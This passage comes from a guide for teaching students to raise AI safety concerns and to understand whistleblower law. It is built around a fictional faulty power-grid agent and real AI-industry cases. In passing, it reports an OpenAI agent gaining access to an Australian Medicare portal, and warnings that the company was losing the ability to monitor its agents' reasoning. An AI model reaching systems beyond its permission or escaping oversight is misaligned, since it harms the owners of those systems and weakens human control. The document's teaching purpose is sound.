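>
> **Evidence.** This morning I froze the network map in the test system, shut down route B and overloaded route A. The agent moved all 40 substations to B, which was dead. The command checker passed every command because it reads the same map. I ran the test three times with the same result. The logs are in the project folder.
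>
> **Severity.** The whole district would lose power. On a freezing night some homes might have no heating until morning, and people could die.
>
> **Uncertainty.** I don't know how often a crew shuts down B by hand while A is close to its limit. We should be able to find out from the control room's records for the last three winters. The supplier thinks a failure on this scale is far less likely than I do.
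>
> **Action.** Before launch, I would like the control system, not the agent, to enforce a limit of three substations an hour unless an operator approves more. Voltage sensors that block a switch to a dead line would be a better long-term fix.
>
> **Next step.** The result meets the condition we agreed for same-day escalation, so I would like us to send this to the head of network operations today.

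The note leaves out her estimates of the probability and the number of deaths, because a manager could spend the whole meeting on them. She should keep her calculation ready in case someone asks.

The date matters because the launch will go ahead if nobody decides anything. A reply on 18 December would leave more than ten weeks to set and test the limit. The request is also something the head of network operations could order that week, whereas "please reconsider the safety of the agent" would leave him to work out what to do.

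Students tend to bury the main point of such notes under a history of the project or an apology for raising the matter. A lecturer can give the note to someone from another course for one minute, take it away, and ask what the writer wants. If the reader doesn't know, the student should rewrite the note.

### When the manager says "after launch"

The team leader reads the note and says, "Good catch. We'll fix it after launch." He has just accepted the danger until the fix is made, but his reply sounds like agreement, and a junior employee may leave the room relieved. After launch, the fix will have to compete with other work, and it will look less urgent with each week that passes without an incident.

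For her second challenge, she could ask what will protect the district between 1 March and the fix. One good answer may be that the agent will only recommend actions at first, and an operator will check the lines and approve every switch until the sensors are in place. The company could then announce its launch on time, and she could in good conscience agree to a fix after launch. She should ask him to confirm the arrangement in writing, including who will check that the agent cannot act alone.

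She has now challenged him twice, so if he has no answer, she should go to the head of network operations that day. She might say, "We agreed that a result like this goes to operations the same day. I'd rather we took it together, so that you can give your view." If he won't come, she sends the same note, copies him in, and adds one neutral sentence: "The team leader proposes to fix this after launch, and I don't think we should run the agent unsupervised until then." Telling him first makes it harder for him to say she went behind his back. He may even be glad she went to operations if he never had the authority to delay the launch.

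If he orders her not to send it, the agreed condition helps her because she would be following a rule he had accepted. She can also ask him to put the order in writing. She would still risk retaliation. If the company has a safety officer whom staff can approach without their manager's permission, she should use that route. She should leave the test records in the company's systems, because copying them to a private account could shift the discussion from safety to her conduct.

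### What trials in medicine and aviation found

Teachers of speaking up can draw on decades of practice in hospitals and airlines, but few good trials have tested whether such training works.

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule*, put 40 trainee anaesthetists through simulated operations in which they had reason to challenge senior doctors and a nurse. Between simulations, the trainees learned the two-challenge rule and practised combining a statement with a question. The researchers rated what the trainees said. After the training, the trainees challenged the doctors more often and more clearly, but their challenges to the nurse did not clearly improve. The study had no untrained comparison group, and by the second simulation the trainees had had some practice and knew what their teachers hoped to see.

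*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports a stricter test. The researchers randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up or to a comparison group, then observed everyone in a simulated operation. They found no significant difference between the groups. A study of this size could miss a modest benefit, but the result is a reason for caution about promising that one workshop will change conduct. Participants said that uncertainty about the problem and respect for the other person's experience were among the things that had held them back. Some said a script helped, although those who had just learned one did not clearly speak up more.

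Both results can be right. Trainees may have more to learn than doctors with settled habits, which would be good news for universities. The improvement in Pian-Smith's study might also have disappeared in a comparison with an untrained group.

Training can also fail because people learn which behaviour is wrong but still don't mention it. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting*, designed an experiment that separates knowing what is wrong from speaking up about it. Anaesthesia teams twice prepared a dummy patient for an operation while a doctor working with the researchers deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Between rounds, every team learned about hygiene, but only some also discussed why they stay silent and learned a simple script for speaking up. Lecturers could copy this design by teaching two groups to find faults but only one to report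 them, then planting a fault in both groups' projects.

Reviews of the wider research cover many studies, but many of these rely on self-reports, which makes the evidence weaker. For example, *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* lists a survey of 2,929 Irish nurses, while a study that observed anaesthesia staff in simulations had 49 participants. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions* covers programmes to reduce unprofessional behaviour in healthcare. The programmes that taught speaking up were often very small. One gave 20 nurses a two-hour rehearsal, and another trained 14 nurses in assertiveness every day for ten days. They also dealt mainly with rudeness and bullying between colleagues, which call for a different conversation from a technical danger.

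Larger programmes have encouraging results, but the evidence is weaker. *Hospital staff reports of coworker positive and unprofessional behaviours across eight hospitals* describes Ethos, a programme that combines speaking-up training with an online system for reporting colleagues' behaviour. After it began, staff at five hospitals rated their own speaking-up skills significantly higher. These ratings may reflect better skills or only greater confidence.

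In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that crew members had spoken up in all but two. This shows that speaking up is often not enough to prevent an accident, although a sample containing only accidents can't show how often it succeeds. The researchers recommend paying more attention to how people listen.

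Trials of this kind are hard to find for AI staff. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used a controlled experiment on any topic. Until there are more, course designers have to judge how much carries over from medicine, and several differences matter:

- A doctor who sees an unwashed hand can point to a rule that everyone in the room knows. The graduate has to explain a fault that nobody has seen before.
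- An operating team has seconds or minutes to respond. An AI team usually has days, which gives the speaker time to check her facts but also makes it easier for everyone to put off a decision.
- In a simulation, the senior doctor is acting and nobody's career is at stake. The graduate will need a reference from her team leader.
- Hospital staff can often see the patient. The people who would lose their heating are miles from the AI team's office.

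The first two differences are good reasons to teach the written note alongside the scripts. They also mean a course should not present a hospital script as a proven method for AI teams.

### Raising a concern together

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report in The Irish Times, one colleague responded in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". So at least some of his colleagues already shared the worry and had discussed it mainly among themselves.

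After he left, safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and an employee of Google DeepMind also spoke publicly about the danger. Each person who speaks up makes the next one a little less conspicuous. Six people told the newspaper that some staff had urged their executives to pause development. It interviewed a dozen employees across several companies, too few to show what most staff thought.

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. The employees may have influenced the timing of these statements more than the opinions behind them. The Hugging Face intrusion in July had already alarmed people at these companies, and both chief executives had written about the dangers of AI long before Coxon resigned.

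Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in the same week. It aims to create stronger safeguards and to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin suggested that people thinking of leaving also consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed. Several of Widder's respondents felt that they had lost any control over the project by resigning, and in one case the company hired a replacement.

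Frontier developers compete for researchers, so a group of researchers can worry an executive, but an electricity distributor could probably replace a junior tester within weeks. The graduate's concern is also much narrower than a call to slow down AI. It is about one map and one launch, so two well-placed colleagues may help her more than a petition with a hundred signatures.

The best way for her to recruit colleagues is to ask them to check her concern. She could ask a teammate to run the frozen-map test without telling him her result, and ask a control-room engineer how often crews shut down route B by hand. If both confirm her concern, all three can sign the note and state what each of them checked. Ten people who sign after only reading her results would add some weight, but the concern would still rest on one test. A software company founder quoted in IT Brew's *what to do when faced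 with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) recommends joining with colleagues to avoid seeming like a "complainer", which is also useful for a newcomer. She should still tell her team leader before she gathers support, or he may think the team is plotting against him.

When people raise a concern together, some may sign because their friends have signed, and a colleague who doubts the finding may keep quiet for the same reasons others kept quiet about the danger. Asking each person for a view before showing them anyone else's reduces this problem.

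A short exercise can teach students why they should share what they know. Each of four students gets one fact about the distributor's system: the agent and the checker read the same map, the map updates every ten minutes, crews move switches by hand, or the agent may move any number of substations at once. None of the facts looks alarming alone. The group has 15 minutes to decide whether the launch should go ahead, and nobody tells them that the facts fit together. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem before the Hugging Face intrusion.

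### If the team punishes dissent

Training individuals can look like a way to avoid fixing their workplaces. Widder and colleagues argue that ethics training may support the idea that the problem is unimaginative engineers and the solution is better training. The engineers in their study had already recognised the problem but lacked the power to act on it. One of them became seriously depressed after raising his concerns went badly, and couldn't face his work email for weeks. A course that gives students only a script for raising concerns may harm those who join a team like his.

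Other evidence suggests that the environment matters. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 with clinical experience, 88 per cent had had a safety concern in the previous month, and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. Those who found their workplace more encouraging were more likely to speak up. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't prove that encouragement causes people to speak up, but the findings fit what Widder's engineers described.

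The objection is right that a course can't fix a team that punishes dissent, and lecturers should tell students so. But the training may still help in the many teams that are neither hostile nor especially good at listening. Their members stay silent out of politeness or uncertainty about the facts, or speak so vaguely that nobody notices the concern. Practice could plausibly help with all of these. One of Widder's interviewees refused to install a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. He took a large risk, and a junior employee might well have lost her job for doing the same, but the managers were evidently able to change their minds.

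Training can still help a student in a hostile team decide what to do. She can learn to notice how the team leader reacts when others bring bad news, to find an ally before she needs one, and to recognise when talking to the same manager again would be pointless. Dismissal and contracts that restrict disclosure may limit her choices, so she should know her legal position before she takes a serious risk.

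Graduates also become team leaders, some within a few years, so courses can prepare them by giving the student who plays the manager a task too. The manager has to restate the concern until the student who raised it agrees that he has understood, then say what he will decide and by when. He may still refuse, but he has to give a reason that the other student could check. One of the hospital programmes in the review of 44 interventions included the unit's managers in its 45-minute session, which seems sensible if the aim is to change how a team behaves.

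Employers also have to support people who raise concerns, and written promises are only a start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI, a frontier developer, 75 per cent for "speak-up culture" because its safety framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, although the evaluators wanted more detail. xAI scored 50 per cent for its wider risk culture, partly because the framework lacked measures such as training. Both scores are based on a document, so a new employee would learn more from hearing what happened to the last person who tried to delay a launch.

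Before a student accepts a placement, both the student and the university can ask how the company treats people who raise concerns. If a company has punished a student for raising a concern in good faith, the university can stop sending students there, which students can't do themselves by learning a script.

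## Teaching students when and how to go outside the organisation

Sometimes a concern reaches the person with the authority to act and doesn't change the decision. Suppose the head of network operations reads the graduate's note, asks the supplier about it, and decides in mid-January to launch on 1 March without the limit of three substations an hour. The distributor's safety officer finds no specific rule against the launch. The graduate can accept the decision, resign, or tell somebody outside the company.

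The lecturer should tell the class that the course can teach them to recognise when they need legal advice but can't replace it. A student's legal position would depend on where she works, the terms of her contract, whom she tells and how she words the report. A small mistake about any of these could leave her without a job or legal protection.

### Six questions to ask before disclosing anything

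Students can work through the decision in this order:

1. Has the internal route failed, or is it unsafe to use?
2. How soon could the harm happen?
3. Who outside could stop it?
4. What law protects this person?
5. What may she disclose?
6. Whom should she ask for advice first?

Advice comes last on the list because an adviser will ask about the other five points. She should still get advice before telling any outsider, except in an emergency.

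The internal route has failed when the people who could stop the project have understood the concern and refused to act, or have let a reasonable deadline pass. A team leader's refusal isn't enough if the head of operations hasn't heard about the problem. The internal route is unsafe when using it would probably lead someone to destroy the evidence, or to dismiss the employee before anyone had looked at her findings. Students should have a specific reason to believe this, because general distrust of managers would justify skipping the internal route every time.

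The answer to the second question determines how much time she has for the rest. If a pump at a waterworks were about to poison a town, the developer should phone the emergency services and think about legal protection later. At the distributor, the launch is six weeks away, and most of the days cold enough that a blackout could kill many people won't come until the following winter. The graduate has time to see a lawyer, and a regulator would have time to order a test.

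The best recipient has power over the organisation and employs staff who can understand the report. Even then, the report may wait in a queue. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year. Critics estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them. The writer therefore needs to explain in the report's first lines what could happen, when, and why this agency can prevent it.

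The same facts can also involve more than one kind of wrongdoing. If a supplier misled investors about how well it had tested its agent, the SEC might be interested. If the supplier defrauded the federal government, the False Claims Act may let an insider sue on the government's behalf and receive part of any money recovered, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains.

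A whistleblower's legal protection depends on who she is, what she reports and whom she tells. A law may cover an employee but not an unpaid student, or a letter to a regulator but not an email to a newspaper. Protection usually gives her a claim after she has been dismissed, which she has to bring and pay for while looking for another job. Students tend to imagine that it stops the dismissal.

What an employee may disclose depends partly on her contract and partly on trade secret law. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* proposes whistleblower protection as one way round the secrecy around companies' algorithms. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked being sued for breaking his confidentiality agreements when he revealed how Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook profiles. America's Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who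 reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The protection applies only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law, so it may not cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

To reduce this risk, the graduate can tell an inspector which folder the test logs are in instead of sending the logs, and the inspector can then demand them from the company.

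She needs advice from a lawyer who represents employees, because the company's own lawyers work for the company. Protect, a charity in Britain, and Transparency International Ireland advise whistleblowers, and the Government Accountability Project supports them in the United States. A union or professional society may also know a suitable lawyer. She should call from her own phone, and she can leave out the names of the company and the product in the first conversation. British and Irish law protect what a worker tells a legal adviser in order to get advice.

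### The law in December 2026

Under most American whistleblower laws for private-sector workers, protection depends on whether the employer has broken a law. This suits AI poorly because a company can often run a very dangerous system lawfully. Keith (2026) confirmed on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

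| Law or channel | Who can use it | For what | Staff of a deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees whose job includes dealing with critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, trainees and job applicants, among others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Yes |
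| EU AI Office's channel | People with information about a breach | Breaches of the AI Act, mainly by developers of general-purpose models | Yes, but seldom the right place to report their own employer |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, agency workers and many trainees | Danger to anyone's health or safety, crimes and breaches of legal duties, among others | Yes |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Paid employees, former employees and some contractors | Breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Yes |
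| New York Attorney General's portal | Workers who know of misconduct at AI companies | Unsafe or illegal conduct | Unclear |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI companies' present and former staff | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to deal with a specific danger | Unclear |

SB 53 lets covered staff report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. But the act does not protect an engineer who foresees a safety incident if her job doesn't involve such incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

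Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, also criticise the act's threshold for harm to people, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries. They campaign for stronger protection, but this is a good point. An employee who expects 30 deaths would have to rely on the act's protection for reporting breaches of its rules, or on California's older labour law, which protects reports that an employer has broken the law.

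The EU's whistleblower directive dates from 2019, and each member state applies it through its own law. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and she may go straight to the authorities, who normally have three months to tell her what they have done. The directive protects her if she goes to the press only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

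The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. An employee who thinks a hospital or electricity company is breaking the AI Act should usually report it to a national authority instead.

Britain has no whistleblower law specific to AI, but its general law suits staff at organisations that deploy AI fairly well because it covers danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. A worker can tell her employer. She can also tell an official body that the government has listed for the subject, if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true. The conditions for going to the press are stricter. No contract can take away these rights, and a worker does not need two years in the job to claim that her employer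 dismissed her for a protected disclosure.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers to use a confidential portal to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. A law firm's alert on Mondaq lists the laws she could use against a company. They include a state law on data security, a federal law against hacking and, from 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act, which will require large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly. The firm thinks companies that deploy AI should take note too.

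The portal gives students somewhere to send a report, but protection from retaliation comes from the state's labour law, which applies to reports about many kinds of employer. Students may easily confuse the two. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception.

### Bills that may never become law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. It would give them six years to bring a claim but pay them no reward. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November.

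Grassley and a Democratic colleague have also proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. Sayidali and colleagues treat protection for contractors as new in the amendment, but Legal 500 finds it in the original bill too. Both sources describe the protections as covering staff of AI companies, so a deployer's staff may not qualify. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

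Congress may also displace some state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers only developers that train models above the computing threshold in SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that general laws and rules for deployers would stay in force. New York's labour law would therefore presumably survive.

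The effect on SB 53 is harder to predict. The act's ban on retaliation doesn't clearly belong to any of the three areas. But the act also protects staff who report breaches of its rules on transparency and incident reporting, and that protection would do little if Congress removed those rules.

The bill's wording is still changing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes an earlier draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить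 слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), reports that before they lose their majority on 3 January, House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer.

The Trump administration has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so SB 53 applies until a court or Congress displaces it.

### The distributor in New York and in Ireland

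If the distributor is in New York State, section 740 covers the graduate because she is a paid employee. A student on an unpaid placement in the same team would probably have no protection. The law generally expects the graduate to try in good faith to tell her employer before telling a public body, and her note of 14 December shows that she did.

She should report to the state's Department of Public Service, which oversees electricity companies. The attorney general's portal is a weaker choice, because the distributor is not obviously an AI company and someone who understands networks needs to read the report.

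Her lawyer would worry most about the phrase "substantial and specific danger". The danger is specific enough, because she can name the fault, the district and the test that reproduces it. Whether it is substantial depends on how a court would treat a very large harm that has about a one in 100 chance of happening each year. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal case about the same phrase, the court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Her case is good on seriousness but weaker on likelihood and timing, and a New York court might see the matter differently.

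The lawyer might therefore suggest a second ground for reporting. No specific rule forbids the agent, but electricity companies in New York have a general duty to provide safe and adequate service, and the graduate could report that the distributor may be about to fall short of it. In California she would rely much more on this kind of argument, because SB 53 does not cover her and the state's older law concerns reports of lawbreaking.

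In Ireland, the Protected Disclosures Act covers workers who report that somebody's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". The graduate could report to the Commission for Regulation of Utilities without telling her employer first, provided she reasonably believes her information is substantially true. If she did not know which body to choose, she could write to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who passes reports on.

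The lawyer would examine the word "likely" closely, because a blackout that kills people is unlikely in any one year. The graduate would argue that residents are in danger as soon as the agent can cut off power to the whole district, just as passengers on a ferry without lifeboats are in danger even if it probably won't sink. That interpretation seems reasonable, but she should ask a lawyer how courts have read the word.

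The AI Act helps her less than students might expect. An AI system that serves as a safety component in electricity supply can count as high-risk, which brings extra duties for its supplier and deployer. Those duties don't apply to such systems until December 2027, nine months after the launch, so the distributor can't yet be breaching them. The AI Office would also be the wrong place to send her report, because she has no evidence that the developer of the underlying model did anything wrong.

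In either place, her report could fit on one page. She would give the launch date, the frozen-map test result and the location of the logs, and ask for an independent test before 1 March. She should also mention that the supplier and her managers disagree, and why. An inspector will learn of the disagreement within a day, and will trust her more if she has already told him.

If the regulator tests the agent and is satisfied, she should probably stop there. She might still be right, but somebody competent has checked her claim, and she would have much less legal protection if she took a disputed accusation to a newspaper. If the regulator never replies, she should go back to her lawyer.

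### Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put shares worth nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues describe this as a choice between the money and his right to warn the public. They add that OpenAI backed down in response to press coverage, and that the law had offered him little help.

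That May, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Even if OpenAI had never used the clause, it could still have kept people quiet, because someone deciding whether to sign had no way of knowing it had never been used.

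In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
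- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body;
- a culture in which staff may criticise openly;
- no retaliation against people who go public with risk-related information after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Lecturers can point out that even these critics treated going public as a last resort and wanted companies to keep the right to protect trade secrets.

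Kokotajlo's case also shows students that they may need a lawyer before they have any concern to report. The graduate probably signed a confidentiality clause with the distributor on her first day without reading it closely. If she resigns, the company may offer her money to stay silent, and by then she may need it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. The company told the news agency AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

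Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had let METR's investigators work in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason for his firing was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

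Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking the company's intellectual property, and Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an error in OpenAI's own systems, and reported it within minutes.

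OpenAI replied on 9 October. In its statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not describe it. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to keep working with outside assessors.

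Critics drew the opposite conclusion. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) wrote that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. Koch also co-wrote the article in favour of stronger whistleblower laws, so he, like OpenAI, has a position to defend.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. In OpenAI's favour, all three had posted about AI risk for weeks while they worked there. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. On the other hand, an accusation with no details is hard to answer. OpenAI may be silent because it wants to keep employment matters private, but a company with a weak case would probably keep quiet too.

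The case also shows why students should check who may receive a report. METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so SB 53 would not obviously protect what the researchers told METR, though it might protect some warnings they gave their managers. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, but these would not necessarily protect an employee who talks to an evaluator. A graduate who works with an outside evaluator should ask her manager to put in writing what she may share. If she finds a document she should not have, she should stop reading and report it.

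### The delay in telling Australia

An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company was slow to tell the Australian government. The incident became public in September 2026. Turner, Scorah and Koch list it with several others that the public learned of after the Hugging Face intrusion, and argue that a company that polices itself shares only what it wants to. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

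A company can have a fair reason to wait briefly before warning a system's owner. Its investigators may not yet know which systems an agent entered, and a mistaken warning would waste the owner's time. But the owner can't look for damage until somebody tells it, so this reason gets weaker every day.

Students could play an employee who sees such an incident in a log and suspects that nobody has told the victim. She should first ask whose job it is to warn the victim and by what date. If the answer is vague, she can go to the company's head of security. If that fails too, students will probably want to email the victim, who could act fastest. But whistleblower laws mostly cover reports to regulators and other authorities, so a direct warning may leave her unprotected. She would do better to ask a lawyer that day which authority can pass the warning on.

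### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases from 1970 onwards at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields. Where they could not find an answer, they gave a range that allows for both answers.

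| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| A grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| Money among the motives | 27% |
| Retaliation of some kind | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on the career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to the career | 17–30% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside, but at least 83 per cent made their final report to an outsider. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Four received death threats.

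The motives deserve some caution, because people like to describe themselves as moral. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case. The table also shows that motives were often mixed. This is useful for students to know, because managers may try to discredit a warning by pointing to the person's grudge, even though someone with a grudge can still be right about the danger.

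The study can't show how often whistleblowers in general suffer retaliation, because all 30 of its whistleblowers are well known, and a dismissal or death threat helps to publicise a case. The lists also leave out most people who reported something without effect and everybody who kept quiet, so the study can't show why some people speak up and others stay silent. Even if the 30 were a fair sample, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 per cent.

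A new graduate also has little in common with these people. Their average age was 45, and about four-fifths of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Someone in her first job has less salary and pension to lose, but she has fewer savings and no reputation to help her find another post. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American, so a class in Dublin should be careful with the figures.

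Beri and Baker conclude that an AI whistleblower office should protect whistleblowers, pay them rewards, accept anonymous reports and offer advice. Most of this is plausible, but their 30 cases are weak evidence for rewards, since only four people had reported through a legal process that could have paid them. The case for rewards rests mainly on economic research and experiments. Advice is closest to what a course can offer. It could help, because many whistleblowers seem to have made decisions under great stress. In an earlier study of 26 people who had exposed drug companies, 13 reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

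### How this teaching goes wrong

Lecturers naturally choose dramatic cases, which usually involve someone taking confidential information outside the organisation. Students may then come to see external disclosure as the normal response to serious danger, and reporting to a manager as timid. Lecturers can correct this by including cases that a manager or safety officer resolved, even though these are less dramatic. A lecturer who uses PubWRIT's whistleblowing exercise could require each group to show in its plan that internal reporting had failed before naming anyone outside the organisation.

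Some courses hide how disclosure can harm the person who makes it, perhaps because the lecturer wants students to be brave. Students who expect gratitude will be badly prepared for months of silence from a regulator, or for colleagues who stop having lunch with them. Presenting ruin as certain is also a mistake, because it would give students an excuse never to report anything. Beri and Baker's table is useful because it includes people whose careers did not suffer. Students should also consider their own circumstances, such as a visa that depends on the employer, without having to explain them to the class.

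The third mistake is to teach law that has lapsed or was never passed. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, so slides from 2025 would now mislead students there. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removed many important safety requirements. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still only a bill, so slides that describe it as protecting anybody are already wrong, and the bill may be gone by the second week of January. In Utah, a legislator withdrew a bill to protect employees who disclose problems earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. A student there who remembers only the headline might think she is already protected.

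Each handout on the law should show a date, where the law applies and who last checked the handout. Somebody should check it again in the week before the class. Laws and bills should be on separate pages, so that a student who keeps only one page does not rely on a bill.

The hour available before a placement is enough for one case. Students could spend the first 20 minutes working in pairs on the six questions, using the graduate's position in mid-January. In the next 25 minutes, an employment lawyer could go through their answers and point out where she would need to know more. In the last 15 minutes, students could discuss costs, then find the number of an advice service and save it in their phones.

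A good answer identifies the point at which the student should stop and call someone, and lists what she would tell that person. If the exercise is graded, markers should not reward students for predicting what a court would decide, since even lawyers disagree about that.

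## Whether training changes what practitioners do

Teachers spend hours on codes, hazard analysis and role-play because they hope students will act differently at work. Researchers have tested that hope by asking people what they believe, what they would do and what they remember doing. Occasionally they have watched people do it. The four kinds of evidence differ a good deal in strength, as the graduate at the electricity distributor shows:

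| What researchers measure | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | She agrees that she could voice a safety concern | Agreeing takes no courage |
| Stated intention | She reads about a faulty switching agent and says she would report it | No manager is refusing her |
| Recalled conduct | Two years later, she says she once reported a fault | She may have forgotten, or improved the story |
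| Observed conduct | A researcher counts her note of 14 December | Most graduates never meet a fault like this, so there is little to count |

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) report in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* that courses mostly rely on surveys of students' satisfaction and awareness, and that only a few studies have looked at students using what they learned in real situations.

### Attitudes

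Horton, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses*, surveyed first-year students about their interest in ethics and their confidence in handling ethical problems. According to Abdalla and colleagues, scores rose when a technical course included an ethics module. A 2023 follow-up compared one module with several. The first module helped again, but further modules in the same semester did not add to students' confidence. Scores then fell between semesters, and a new module only restored them to the earlier level.

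This suggests that a university should spread its teaching hours over several years, as the ten-hour plan does. An attitude that fades between semesters may also not last until a graduate's second year at work. The main weakness of both studies is that students rated their own confidence.

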